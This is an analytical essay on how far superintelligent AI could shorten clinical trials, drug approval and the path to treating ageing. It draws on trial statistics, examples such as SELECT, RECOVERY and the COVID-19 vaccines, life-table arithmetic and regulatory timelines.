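It took an average of 31.4 weeks to identify and select hospitals and get a phase 2 or 3 trial ready to start, a month longer than ten years before, according to Tufts CSDD's *First Comprehensive Clinical Site Initiation Benchmark* (2018). The start-up stage alone took 145 days in 2014–2018, CenterWatch reports. Trials in several countries repeat much of this work. *Hurdles for the Delivery of Multinational Randomized Clinical Trials* separately measures the waits for the hospital to sign its contract, for regulators and ethics committees to approve the plan, and for the first patient to join.

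Recruitment comes next. It took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, according to Applied Clinical Trials. One reason is that companies have become more selective about participants. *Evolution of drug development* (Aitken, 2024) shows that between 2013 and 2023 the number of eligibility criteria and the number of participants each rose by 32%, while the number of hospitals and clinics per trial fell by 9%. After the last patient's final visit, staff need about 36 days to check and finalize the data.

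Between phases, a company studies its results, raises money and prepares the next trial. *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (Roland, 2025) reports that these gaps totaled 32 months at their peak in 2022 and 17 months in 2024. They grew by three months in 2025, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

Together these figures give a rough picture of a ten-year programme:

| Part of the process | Months | Share |
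|---|---|---|
| Recruiting patients | 49 | 41% |
| Following them after recruitment ends | 35 | 29% |
| Review by regulators | 12 | 10% |
| Setting up phases 2 and 3 | 10 | 8% |
| Idle time between phases | 10 | 8% |
| Checking and closing the data | 4 | 3% |

The calculation assumes that all three trials take the same time to recruit, and it counts the set-up of phases 2 and 3 as part of the 20 months of gaps. Follow-up is the time left after subtracting the other rows, about 12 months per trial. Adding 16 months of recruitment makes 28 months, almost exactly the 854 days that CenterWatch gives for running a pivotal trial, the kind on which approval depends. But the underlying figures come from different sets of trials, and how the time is split varies a lot by disease. Cancer drugs spend almost 12 years in the three phases and other drugs almost eight, according to CenterWatch's *Oncology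 Trials Outpacing Rest of the Field in Complexity and Duration*.

If a superintelligence did all the paperwork instantly, left no gaps between phases and found every patient on the day a trial opened, about three years of follow-up and a year of review would remain, going by the table. Amodei thinks very effective drugs could reach patients in about a year, but for that to happen researchers would also have to shorten the follow-up.

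### Why strong treatments are quicker to prove

How long a trial must follow its participants depends largely on how often the outcome being measured occurs. A trial of a drug to prevent heart attacks can't show whether the drug prevents them until some participants have had one. Researchers therefore plan many large trials to run until a set number of *events*, such as deaths or heart attacks, have occurred.

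The number they need depends on the *hazard ratio*, the event rate in the treated group divided by the rate in the control group. A ratio of 0.5 means that the drug halves the risk, and a ratio of 1 means that it does nothing. Because of luck, the ratio that researchers measure will differ somewhat from the true one. With two equal groups and d events in total, the natural logarithm of the measured ratio typically misses the true value by about 2/√d. (Statisticians call this the standard error.) By convention, a result counts as convincing if the logarithm is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens by luck one time in twenty when the drug is useless. For a 90% chance of reaching that threshold, the true effect has to lie another 1.28 standard errors beyond it. So

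|ln HR| = (1.96 + 1.28) × 2/√d, which gives d = 4(1.96 + 1.28)²/(ln HR)².

Because the formula squares the logarithm, trials need many more events to detect small effects. A trial needs about 3,800 events to detect a 10% cut in risk, compared with about 88 to detect a halving.

SELECT, a trial of the weight-loss drug semaglutide, shows how many years this can take. Novo Nordisk tested whether the drug prevented heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease in overweight people who already had heart or artery disease but not diabetes. Its researchers planned for a hazard ratio of 0.83, for which the formula gives about 1,210 events, and set a target of 1,225. They recruited 17,604 people in 41 countries between October 2018 and March 2021 and gave half of them weekly injections of semaglutide and the other half a placebo.

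*Semaglutide and Cardiovascular Outcomes in Obesity without Diabetes* (Lincoff et al., 2023) reported that after an average of 40 months, 569 people on semaglutide had had one of the three events, compared with 701 on the placebo, a hazard ratio of 0.80. The company had announced the trial's success in August 2023, nearly five years after the first patient joined. Semaglutide was already on sale as a diabetes drug when the trial began, so the researchers knew a good deal about its dose and safety.

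How long would the same trial have taken if the drug had been stronger or weaker? About 2.4% of the placebo group had an event each year. Using that rate and the actual pace of recruitment, the formula gives these times:

| Hazard ratio | Events needed | Time from first patient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3,800 | 10 years 8 months |
| 0.83 | 1,210 | 4 years 4 months |
| 0.5 | 88 | 14 months |
| 0.2 | 17 | 7 months |

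(The estimate for 0.83 is a few months short of the real duration, partly because it ignores people who drop out and the time it takes to finish up.)

Amodei is therefore right about the main point. If superintelligence designed drugs that cut the risk of a heart attack by half or more, researchers could prove that they worked in about a year, even with today's slow recruitment. Or they could keep the original length of four years and four months and run a smaller trial, which would need only about 1,600 volunteers for a drug that halves the risk. Smaller trials would matter if superintelligence produced many more candidate drugs. Trials took in about 1.5 million people in 2023, according to the IQVIA Institute. Ten times as many trials would need about 15 million people if the drugs were as weak as today's, but far fewer if they were stronger.

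Imatinib, a pill for a blood cancer called chronic myeloid leukaemia, is a good precedent for fast testing. Doctors gave it to the first patients in June 1998. Of the 54 patients who took at least 300 milligrams a day in the phase 1 trial, 53 saw their blood counts return to normal. This clearly wasn't luck, even without a large control group, and American regulators approved the drug in May 2001. Testing and approval still took nearly three years for one of the most striking successes in cancer medicine, though a superintelligence might have shortened that by running the trials or writing the application.

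### What a stronger drug can't speed up

The formula assumes that a drug starts to work at once. Many diseases develop over decades, and a drug that acts early in that process may do nothing for people who are close to falling ill. The brain changes of Alzheimer's disease begin perhaps 15 or 20 years before the symptoms, so most of the people who fell ill in the first few years of a prevention trial would already have had advanced disease when it began. Even a drug that worked perfectly might look useless. A trial of a drug against ageing itself would have the same problem to a greater degree.

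The vaccines against HPV, the virus that causes cervical cancer, show how long testing can take. American regulators approved the first one in 2006 because it prevented abnormal growths that can turn into cancer. Strong evidence that vaccination prevents the cancer itself came in 2020, when researchers in Sweden reported that women vaccinated before they were 17 had an 88% lower rate of cervical cancer than unvaccinated women. Although the vaccine was extremely effective, the researchers had to wait for vaccinated girls to reach the ages at which women get cervical cancer.

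Harms can also take a long time to appear. Starting in the 1940s, doctors gave the hormone diethylstilbestrol to millions of pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in the women's daughters, who were by then in their teens and early twenties. A superintelligence might have predicted the danger from the chemistry, but a one-year trial of the mothers, however large, would not have revealed it.

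Researchers can find rare harms only by treating a lot of people. If a side effect affects one person in 10,000, they need to treat about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine caused a dangerous kind of blood clot in roughly one recipient in 50,000 to 100,000. Its trials had included tens of thousands of people, and doctors recognised the problem only after millions had received it.

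A trial that proves benefit sooner also provides less evidence about long-term safety. In the seven-month version of SELECT, the average participant would have taken the drug for only three or four months by the end of the trial. For drugs that people take for years against conditions that aren't life-threatening, international guidelines recommend collecting safety data on about 1,500 people, including at least 100 who have taken the drug for a full year. Testing these drugs therefore takes at least a year, however well they work.

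How much this matters depends on the patient. Someone with months to live has little reason to worry about a cancer that might appear in 2050, and regulators already accept more uncertainty in drugs for the dying. The case for a long trial is much stronger when the patient is a healthy 40-year-old, who has a lot to lose from a pill with unknown long-term effects. If regulators kept treating these cases differently, the lag could be a year or two for some fast-moving fatal diseases and far longer for prevention. The shorter lag would help the people with the least time left, but many of them have several diseases at once, or damage that a drug can't repair, and would have benefited most from treatment decades earlier.

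### Which shortcuts work?

An *adaptive* trial changes as results come in, for instance by dropping a dose that isn't working. A *platform* trial tests several treatments against one shared control group and can add new ones without starting again. Roland found that 19% of trials in 2024 used these or similar designs.

The most famous platform trial is RECOVERY, which British researchers began in March 2020 to find treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19. They set it up in nine days and recruited 10,000 patients in two months, according to Xtalks' *World Clinical Trials Day 2026 looks at the science setbacks and systems* (2026). By June they knew that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Of the patients who received it, 22.9% died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% of those who received only usual care. Among patients on ventilators, 29.3% died with dexamethasone and 41.4%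 without it. That month the researchers also reported that hydroxychloroquine, which many doctors were prescribing, didn't reduce deaths.

Dexamethasone cut the death rate by 17%, the same size of effect that SELECT was designed to detect. RECOVERY took about three months and SELECT took nearly five years. Good organisation explains part of the difference. RECOVERY's researchers kept their forms short, worked through a single national health service and used its records to find out who had died. But the disease they were treating also killed a quarter of their patients within four weeks, while only about 2.4% of SELECT's placebo group had an event in a whole year. Dexamethasone was also about 60 years old, so the researchers could skip the early phases. Platform trials can save some of the recruitment time and much of the time spent on set-up and gaps, which is about a sixth of the total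 in the table above, but they can't shorten the wait for heart attacks to happen.

Surrogate endpoints would save far more time if researchers could trust them. Since the late 1990s, regulators have approved HIV drugs because they lower the amount of virus in the blood, which takes months to establish. This measurement works because the virus causes the disease, and patients on these drugs do live much longer. Other surrogates have failed. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because people with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. When researchers compared two of these drugs with a placebo, the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but 63 of the 755 patients who took them died within about ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

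Torcetrapib, a more recent failure, raised "good" cholesterol by 72% and lowered "bad" cholesterol by 25%. Pfizer tested it on about 15,000 people and stopped the trial in 2006, after 93 people on the drug had died, compared with 59 in the control group. Cancer drugs approved on the basis of measures such as tumour shrinkage also have a mixed record. Kim and Prasad (2015), in *Cancer Drugs Approved on the Basis of a Surrogate End Point and Subsequent Overall Survival*, looked at 36 such approvals by American regulators. Several years later, randomised trials had shown that 5 of the treatments helped patients live longer and 18 did not, while the effect of the other 13 on survival was still unknown.

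A superintelligence would probably find better surrogates than cholesterol. It could start with the frozen blood samples that many finished trials have kept, along with records of who later died. But torcetrapib's developers also had a marker that predicted heart disease well, and the drug raised blood pressure, which the marker didn't capture. A new kind of drug could always have effects that left no trace in the old samples. I expect regulators to insist on a long trial for the first drug of each kind and to accept the surrogate for later ones, as they did with drugs that lower "bad" cholesterol, so the first patients would still have to wait.

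AI already helps with recruitment on a small scale. *Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models* (Jin and colleagues, 2024) found that its system judged whether a patient met each of a trial's criteria with 87% accuracy and cut the time doctors spent on screening by about 43%. Across the industry, though, recruitment got slower in 2025. Screening may not be the main obstacle. In a 2019 review of studies of American cancer patients, Unger and colleagues found that more than half had no suitable trial at their hospital and that only about 8% joined one. Opening trials at many more hospitals would help, and a superintelligence could do most of the paperwork, but people would still have to examine the patients.

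If all 17,604 of SELECT's participants had joined on the first day, the trial would have taken about 38 months instead of 52. This would have shortened it by 14 months, less than the 29 months that recruitment took, because early participants were already having heart attacks while later ones were still signing up.

Simulated control groups would let every participant have the new drug, because researchers would predict from past patients' records what would have happened to the participants without it. If the prediction were perfect, a trial of a fairly weak drug would need only about a quarter as many events, because luck would no longer affect the control group and everyone would be in the treated group. SELECT would then have needed about 300 events instead of 1,210. But if the model overestimated the participants' risk without the drug by 20%, a useless drug would appear to cut the risk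 by 17%, and Novo Nordisk would have wrongly concluded that it worked.

Errors of that size are common. For years, women who took hormones after the menopause seemed to have much less heart disease than women who didn't, largely because they were healthier and richer to begin with. In 2002, a randomised trial of 16,608 women found that a common combination of hormones raised the risk of heart disease by 29%. A superintelligence would correct for health and wealth far better than researchers did in the 1990s, but it couldn't correct for facts that nobody had recorded.

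Comparisons with past patients work well when the drug has a large effect and the disease is predictable. Spinal muscular atrophy, in its severe form, usually kills babies before they are two. In a small trial of a gene therapy for the disease, all 15 babies were alive without permanent breathing support at 20 months, compared with 8% of earlier, untreated babies. American regulators approved the therapy in 2019 without a randomised trial.

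The last shortcut is to infect volunteers on purpose. Researchers then don't have to wait for people to catch the disease, and they need only a few dozen or a few hundred participants. In 2016 American regulators approved a cholera vaccine largely because it had protected about 90% of volunteers who drank the bacteria ten days after vaccination. Doctors can cure cholera easily, so the risk was small. For COVID-19 the first such study began in Britain only in March 2021, when vaccines were already in use. The researchers infected healthy people aged 18 to 29, who were the least likely to become seriously ill and the least in need of a vaccine. The method can't be used for heart disease, cancer or dementia, because doctors can't give volunteers these diseases and then cure them.

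## Would curing diseases be enough, or must ageing itself be treated?

Heart disease, cancer and dementia take decades to develop, so they mostly kill old people, and drugs to prevent them are slow to test. About 56 million people died in 2019, the last year before the pandemic. Heart and circulatory disease killed about 18 million of them, cancer about 10 million, chronic lung disease about 4 million and dementia nearly 2 million. Roughly half were 70 or older, and another quarter were between 50 and 69. About 5 million were children under five, most of whom died of infections or problems around birth that doctors can already prevent or treat.

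After early adulthood, a person's risk of dying in a given year doubles about every eight years. In rich countries it is around 0.2% at 40 and 10% at 85. Bostrom's 1,400-year figure depends on this rise never happening, which would require scientists to eliminate ageing itself, as NDTV's *Humans Could Live For 1,400 Years* explains. The oldest person with a verified age, Jeanne Calment, died in 1997 at 122.

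### What one cure is worth

Demographers use a *cause-deleted life table* to estimate how much a cure would lengthen life. They take a population's death rates at each age, set the rate for one cause to zero, leave the others unchanged, and calculate how long people would then live. *The adult mortality profile by cause of death*, which applies the method to ten Latin American countries, warns that the results are a counterfactual exercise, not a forecast.

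Curing a major disease would add fewer years of life than most people would guess. Eliminating all cancer in Japan in 1995 would have added 3.84 years to men's life expectancy at birth and 2.76 years to women's, according to *Analysis of Sex, Age and Disease Factors Contributing to Prolonged Life Expectancy*. For people who had already reached 65, it would have added 2.69 and 1.72 years. *Analysis of death causes of residents in poverty-stricken Areas in 2020* estimates that in Liangshan, a poor region of south-west China, ending cancer would have added 1.8 years and ending heart disease 2.8, the most for any single cause. So the common claim that curing cancer would add about three years is fair for a rich country and a little high for a poor one.

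The gains are small because people saved from one illness soon die of another. Suppose cancer causes a quarter of deaths at every age. Curing it leaves people with three quarters of their old hazard, which is the hazard they had 3.3 years earlier. They have gained about 3.3 years, and then their risk goes on doubling as before. If a cure removes a share f of deaths at every age,

years gained ≈ 8 × log₂(1/(1 − f)).

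Halving the death rate at every age adds about eight years to life expectancy. Cancer, heart and circulatory disease, and dementia together cause a little over half of the world's deaths, and ending all three would add almost nine years. That is more than the roughly seven years found by adding up the gains from each cure separately, because a person saved from cancer lives long enough to benefit from the cure for heart disease. This supports using an AI to work on many diseases at once. But to add 20 years, the gain in Bostrom's more modest case, doctors would have to prevent more than 80% of deaths at every age.

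Curing a disease adds far more to life expectancy when the disease kills young people. *Mortality transition over a quarter century in rural South Africa* estimates that eliminating HIV and tuberculosis in 2004–07, when deaths from them peaked in the study area, would have added 10 years to the life expectancy of 15-year-old boys and 14.7 years to that of girls. By 2017–18, after deaths from both diseases had fallen, the gain would have been about three years.

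Treating one disease at a time may also lengthen the period in which people are ill. In *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, the cancer researcher Mikhail Blagosklonny (2021) argues that modern medicine mostly does this by keeping sick people alive, whereas slowing ageing would postpone all the diseases of old age together. His criticism applies less to cures than to current treatments, but a man cured of cancer at 80 would still have the same ageing arteries and brain.

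The table shows how many years a person could expect to live after different kinds of treatment, if the hazard is 0.2% at 40 and doubles every eight years.

| Treatment | Person aged 40 | Person aged 85 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 years | 6 years |
| A cure for a quarter of all deaths | 41 years | 8 years |
| Cures for 90% of all deaths | 64 years | 22 years |
| Ageing at half speed from now on | 62 years | 7 years |
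| No further ageing | 500 years | 10 years |
| Body restored to that of a healthy 20-year-old | 1,400 years | 1,400 years |

(The hazard seems to rise more slowly after about 100, so the table is slightly too pessimistic about very old people.)

Stopping ageing would add centuries to a 40-year-old's life expectancy but only about four years to an 85-year-old's, because the 85-year-old would still have a 10% chance of dying every year. A drug that halved the speed of ageing would help the 85-year-old no more than a cure for cancer would. For the oldest people, large gains depend on *rejuvenation*, meaning treatment that reverses ageing.

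### What researchers can do so far

Scientists can make many short-lived animals live longer. In 2009, researchers at the Barshop Institute in Texas and two other laboratories found that rapamycin, a drug that transplant patients take, lengthened the lives of mice by roughly a tenth, even though treatment began at an age equivalent to about 60 in people. Later work in marmosets, small monkeys, found smaller benefits than enthusiasts had hoped, according to Texas Public Radio's *San Antonio's Barshop Institute to test three approved drugs for slowing aging* (2026).

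The Barshop Institute now plans to test rapamycin, semaglutide and the diabetes drug dapagliflozin in people. Its trial, VITAL-H, will enrol 726 adults in their sixties, assign each to one of the drugs or a placebo, and follow them for three years. With about 180 people in each group and a death rate of a little over 1% a year, only six or seven in the placebo group are likely to die, far too few to show whether any of the drugs prolongs life. The researchers will instead measure blood markers and *intrinsic capacity*, a World Health Organization score that covers movement, thinking, senses and vitality.

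Another trial, called TAME (Targeting Aging with Metformin), has been in preparation for about ten years. Metformin is a cheap diabetes drug, and no company stands to make much money by proving it has another use, so its supporters have struggled to fund a trial. Khaberni's *مفاجأة علمية.. دواء سكري شائع قد يصبح علاجا لإبطاء الشيخوخة* describes a plan to enrol 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 without diabetes at 14 American institutions. It also describes a 2024 study in which metformin slowed brain ageing in male monkeys by about six years over 40 months of treatment, but most of the other evidence comes from worms, mice and patient records. If metformin cut the death rate by a fifth, a trial of this size would need more than ten years to prove it from deaths alone, so TAME's designers also want to count new cases of several diseases. According to a review described in Aging-US's *Metformin Emerges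 as a Promising Candidate at the Intersection of Aging* (2026), researchers still have to work out which people metformin might help and which outcomes to measure.

Dogs may get a drug for longer life before people do. Large dogs often live for only about ten years, so a trial can show fairly soon whether a drug extends their lives. In February 2025 the veterinary branch of the US Food and Drug Administration accepted that LOY-002, a daily pill for older dogs from the San Francisco company Loyal, had a reasonable expectation of being effective. That is one of several requirements for conditional approval, which would allow Loyal to sell the pill while it finished proving that it works. Regulators can evidently accept longer life as the purpose of a drug, at least in a species that lives briefly enough for a trial to measure the effect.

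None of these drugs is likely to make an old body young again, but *partial reprogramming* might. In 2006 the Japanese biologist Shinya Yamanaka showed that four genes could turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell. A cell that goes all the way back loses its identity as a skin or brain cell, and can form a tumour. Researchers therefore try to switch on some of the genes for a short time, so that the cell recovers its youthful features but keeps its identity. David Sinclair, a Harvard geneticist, thinks this could work because ageing comes largely from the loss of the chemical marks that control which genes a cell uses, and not from irreversible damage. He makes this argument in a press release from Life Biosciences (2026), a company he co-founded.

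The company treated its first patient in June 2026. *World-first* (Ledford, 2026) explains that doctors inject a harmless virus carrying three of Yamanaka's genes into the eye of a person with glaucoma, which destroys the nerve leading from the eye to the brain. The genes switch on when the patient takes an antibiotic and off when the patient stops. The same three genes had restored some sight in old mice and in mice with glaucoma. The trial will treat up to 12 people, mainly to test whether the method is safe. Matt Kaeberlein, who studies ageing and runs a preventive medicine company, told Ledford that the potential for catastrophic side effects is high, which makes the eye a sensible place to start.

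In October, Life Biosciences (2026) reported on the first three patients after 56 days. None had a serious side effect, and the trial's safety board agreed to triple the dose. In two of them, at least 28% of the points in a standard visual field test had improved noticeably. But visual field tests vary a good deal from day to day, and the trial has no control group. The company's chief scientist told Ledford that the company wasn't looking at whole-body rejuvenation yet.

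International Business Times' *Can AI Help Reverse Aging?* reports that OpenAI and the start-up Retro Biosciences used a specialised AI model to redesign Yamanaka's proteins, and that cells in the laboratory then produced over 50 times as much of certain stem-cell markers. The natural proteins convert fewer than one cell in 1,000, so a large improvement would matter. Nobody knows yet whether the new versions are safe in animals or people. As of September 2026, no treatment had been proven to extend healthy human life.

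### The argument over the limits to lifespan

In 2024 Jay Olshansky, who studies the statistics of ageing at the University of Illinois Chicago, and three colleagues published *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*. They defined radical life extension as a gain of about 0.3 years of life expectancy per calendar year. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* traces the dispute back to Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel, who reported in 2002 that women's life expectancy in the leading country had risen by three months a year for 160 years, with no sign of a limit.

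Olshansky's team studied the eight countries with the highest life expectancy, together with Hong Kong and the United States, from 1990 to 2019. Life expectancy rose by an average of 6.5 years in the eight countries and Hong Kong, according to 24tv.ua's *Футуролог говорит, что уже скоро продолжительность жизни будет расти быстрее*, or less than three months a year, and progress slowed over the period. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* reports that at current death rates about 5% of girls and 2% of boys in these places would live to 100. The study also found that raising women's life expectancy from 88 to 89 would require a 20.3% cut in death rates at all ages, and raising men's from 82 to 83 a 9.5% cut. The eight-year rule above gives 8% for one extra year, so it is about right for men but overstates the benefit of cures for long-lived women. A life expectancy of 110 would require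 eliminating most of today's major causes of death.

The paper's critics mostly accept these numbers. Aubrey de Grey, a longtime campaigner against ageing, called the paper an "appalling example" of a title that doesn't match the evidence. He agreed that life expectancy can rise by more than another decade only with breakthroughs against ageing, but said the paper gave no reason to think them implausible. Olshansky and his colleagues write that their limits aren't "brick walls". In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky that someone already alive would live to 150. Both agreed that this would take a breakthrough, probably by the middle of this century, and Austad says the 2024 paper changes nothing about the bet.

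The two sides disagree mainly about whether anyone will learn to treat ageing, which can't be determined from death rates between 1990 and 2019. Olshansky's team said that nobody could yet measure the effect of future advances, and did not try to forecast what AI might do. Olshansky, quoted in Pink.rs' *Ljudi danas žive dvaput duže nego u 19. veku*, put the burden of proof on AI researchers and called AI a buzzword with no results in longevity so far. That was a reasonable description of AI in 2025, but it is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do.

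Amodei's forecasts for disease and lifespan both assume powerful AI. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease* reports his suggestion that the average lifespan could reach 150. He notes that life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, that drugs can lengthen the lives of rats by up to 50%, and that some turtles live for 200 years. The doubling is the weakest argument, because most of it came from saving children, which can't happen twice. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, expect slower gains for people born between 1939 and 2000, and trace over half of the slowdown to death rates under the age of five. The turtles are better evidence because they show that an animal can live that long, though they don't show how to make a person do so.

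Amodei also hopes for *escape velocity*, the point at which medicine adds more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. De Grey argued in *Escape Velocity* (2004) that a modest success against ageing would probably lead to much larger ones. If he is right, people alive today wouldn't need a complete cure for ageing within their lifetimes, only a first treatment that kept them alive until a better one arrived.

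American life tables give a 60-year-old man another 21.79 years and a 61-year-old man another 21.04, according to 24tv.ua, so medicine would have to add about nine months every year to keep his remaining life expectancy from falling. The inventor Ray Kurzweil thinks that it now adds about four months a year and that AI and simulated biology will raise this to a full year, a rate known as longevity escape velocity, by 2029. In June 2026 Business Today's *Could today's 40-year-olds live forever?* (2026) gave his date as 2032. Olshansky told Popular Mechanics that escape velocity was "voodoo demography". The immunologist Derya Unutmaz is as hopeful as Kurzweil and has suggested that the next ten years of research may add 50 years to a person's life, according to FoundMyFitness' *Why AI Could Add Decades to Your Lifespan*.

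*Artificial intelligence in life extension* proposes that today's narrower AI could find combinations of drugs and better measures of ageing, which could help some people alive today survive until more advanced AI exists. A delay in developing that AI would then be less harmful.

### How would anyone prove that a treatment worked?

A regulator could approve a drug that lengthens life without knowing that it adds 40 years. It would need to know only that the drug keeps people alive longer than they would otherwise have lived, and that could show up very quickly. Thomas Ramge, who has written a book on the end of ageing, argues that even a perfect drug wouldn't help people soon, because the world would have to wait at least 50 years for proof that a treatment lengthened human life by 50%. He is right about the wait for that proof, but people could get the drug before then.

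Suppose researchers give a rejuvenating treatment to 1,000 people aged 85 and a placebo to another 1,000. In a year, about 100 people in the placebo group will die. If the treatment halves the death rate, about 50 in the treated group will die, making about 150 deaths in total. By the formula for trial size, researchers need about 88 deaths to detect an effect that large, so they would have a result after about seven months. The effect would be obvious even sooner if the treatment gave 85-year-olds the death rate of 20-year-olds. After three months, about 25 people on the placebo would have died, and probably nobody on the treatment.

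If all 2,000 people were 40 years old, with a 0.2% risk of death a year, two people on the placebo and one on the treatment would die in a typical year. At that rate, it would take 29 years to reach 88 deaths, but the participants' risk would rise as they aged, so the trial would take about 15 years. A trial with 100,000 people aged 40 would finish in seven months, as fast as the trial with 2,000 people aged 85, but it would cost much more and expose 50,000 healthy people to a new treatment.

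The seven-month figure depends on the treatment reversing ageing immediately. Drugs that only slow ageing would be much harder to test, because the treated and control groups would start at the same biological age. If a drug halved the speed of ageing, the hazard ratio for death would be 0.96 after one year and 0.81 after five. A trial of such a drug in 2,000 people aged 85 would need about nine years to show a benefit, and by then about 70% of the participants would be dead. If rapamycin and metformin affect ageing in people at all, they probably only slow it.

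Even if a trial in old people were very successful, nobody could tell after seven months whether the treated patients would stay younger, or whether they had gained eight years once and would then age as before. With a one-time gain, an 85-year-old whose hazard halved would live for about ten more years instead of six. That is a fine result for one treatment, but far short of 1,400. Researchers could learn how long the benefit lasted only by following the first patients, so later patients would know a little more than the first ones did.

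As with other drugs, the young have more to lose from side effects. If a reprogramming treatment gave one patient in 100 a fatal cancer every year but halved the death rate from all other causes, it would cut an 85-year-old's yearly risk of death from 10% to 6% but raise a 40-year-old's from 0.2% to 1.1%. Doctors could therefore offer rejuvenation to the very old within perhaps a year or two of having something that works. Healthy 40-year-olds would have good reason to wait for long-term safety results, since they would be unlikely to die in the meantime.

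### Ageing clocks and the question of what to approve

An *ageing clock* could shorten the wait for younger people. It is a formula that uses chemical marks on DNA or proteins in the blood to estimate how old a person's body is or how soon they are likely to die. If a treatment reliably improved the clock's reading, and a better reading reliably meant a longer life, researchers could test the treatment on 40-year-olds in a year or two. Amodei thinks AI would help most by searching quickly for measures of this kind.

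Current clocks don't justify that much trust. In September 2026 Insilico reported that rentosertib, its lung drug, had lowered patients' biological age on six clocks, while patients on a placebo had changed little. The analysis used blood from 42 of the trial's 71 patients, according to International Business Times. All of them had a serious lung disease, and a drug that relieved it could make their blood look younger without slowing ageing elsewhere in the body. The larger trial that began in July, with about 320 patients, will test whether rentosertib treats the lung disease, so it won't settle whether the drug slows ageing.

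Clocks also give conflicting results. Newsbomb's *Μπορεί οι σημερινοί κάτω των 50 να ζήσουν πολύ περισσότερο* reports that after healthy people ate less for two years in the CALERIE trial, one DNA clock showed them ageing 2–3% more slowly, while two others showed no significant improvement. If the first clock was right, a 40-year-old who kept up the diet would gain about eight months of life.

A superintelligence could probably design a far better clock, but it would still have to check the clock against deaths, and the trial in 85-year-olds would be a good place to do this. If the people whose measured age fell the most were also the least likely to die, researchers could use the same clock in 70-year-olds, and then in younger people. A clock that worked at 85 might fail at 40, because a 40-year-old's cancer may start with changes that a clock built from old people's blood doesn't measure.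 This risk would shrink as results came in from each age group.

Regulators don't treat ageing as a disease. Ramge writes that the American and European authorities don't approve drugs against ageing as such, so drug companies have little direct reason to develop them. In March 2026 the drug company Transposon Therapeutics said that American regulators had approved no therapy to extend healthy life. The World Health Organization considered listing "old age" as a diagnosis, but replaced the term with wording about a decline in intrinsic capacity after critics complained that it would encourage doctors to give up on older patients.

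This would be a serious obstacle for a pill that slowed ageing in healthy 50-year-olds, because its makers would have no recognised illness to name on the application. It matters much less for rejuvenation. A company can seek approval for one disease of old age at a time, as Life Biosciences is doing. It could also ask regulators to approve a treatment that reduces deaths among people over 80, since they already accept survival as an endpoint and wouldn't have to decide whether ageing is a disease.

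## How long does approval take, and how fast can it go?

When a company has finished its trials, it sends the results to a regulator, whose staff check the data, inspect the factory and decide whether the company may sell the drug. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to do this in ten months for an ordinary drug and six for one that promises a major improvement. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA first takes 60 days to check that the application is complete, for a total of about 12 or 8 months. PBS cites outside experts who say these reviews are already the fastest in the world. The European Medicines Agency has 210 days, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions, and the European Commission then has up to 67 days to issue the licence, so the whole process usually takes more than a year.

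Regulators affect the timetable much more through the evidence they demand than through the time they take to review it. In the ten-year programme described earlier, review took about 12 months, while recruiting and following patients took 84. If the FDA had reviewed the application overnight, the programme would still have taken about nine years.

Review time would matter more if superintelligence shortened the other steps. If it removed all the paperwork, gaps and recruitment, an overnight review would cut the remaining four years to three. For the very effective drugs that Amodei thinks could reach patients in about a year, a ten-month review would take up most of that time.

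### Eleven months for a vaccine

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020, and the FDA authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech on 11 December. Design was the quickest part. The American company Moderna, which made a similar vaccine, settled on its design within two days of seeing the sequence, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. Researchers already knew from years of work on two related viruses, SARS and MERS, which protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape.

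Pfizer and BioNTech first tested several versions in people in April. They began the final trial on 27 July, merging phases 2 and 3, and enrolled about 43,500 people. Companies also made doses in bulk before they knew whether the vaccines worked. This would normally be reckless, because they would have to throw the doses away if a trial failed, but governments took on much of the risk. The United States gave Moderna nearly $1 billion for development and ordered 100 million doses for another $1.5 billion. Pfizer turned down American development money, but the United States agreed to buy $1.95 billion of doses if the FDA authorised the vaccine, and Germany gave BioNTech up to €375 million.

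The high infection rate also sped up the trial. Pfizer's final analysis needed 164 cases of COVID-19 among the volunteers, and the autumn wave produced them quickly. The company announced results from 94 cases on 9 November and from 170 cases nine days later. Of those 170 people, 162 had received the placebo and 8 the vaccine. At a tenth of the infection rate, collecting that many cases would have taken well over a year.

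By then, the timing depended on an FDA safety rule, which called for at least two months of follow-up after the second dose for half of the participants. Pfizer applied as soon as it had this data, and the FDA took three weeks to decide. The two doses were three weeks apart, so the rule alone required nearly three months. Amodei's suggestion that the whole process could have taken two months therefore implies a looser safety rule as well as a faster trial. The December decision was only an emergency authorisation, and full approval came the following August, after longer follow-up.

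### What AIDS activists changed

AZT, the first drug against HIV, also had a head start, since chemists had made it in 1964 as a possible cancer treatment. Doctors gave it to the first AIDS patient in July 1985. In a trial of 282 patients the following year, 19 people on the placebo and one on AZT died, so the researchers stopped it early and offered everyone the drug. The FDA approved AZT in March 1987, 20 months after the first patient received it.

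Activists thought the agency was still far too slow. In October 1988 more than a thousand protesters surrounded its headquarters in Maryland, demanding access to drugs that were still in trials. Many had studied the trial rules closely and had specific changes to propose. In 1992 the FDA created *accelerated approval*, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint, provided it later proves the benefit.

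In March 1996 the FDA approved indinavir, one of a powerful new group of HIV drugs, 42 days after the company applied. American deaths from HIV fell from about 31,000 that year to about 16,500 in 1997. If the new drugs caused the whole fall, they were saving about 1,200 lives a month, and ten-month reviews would have led to roughly 10,000 more deaths.

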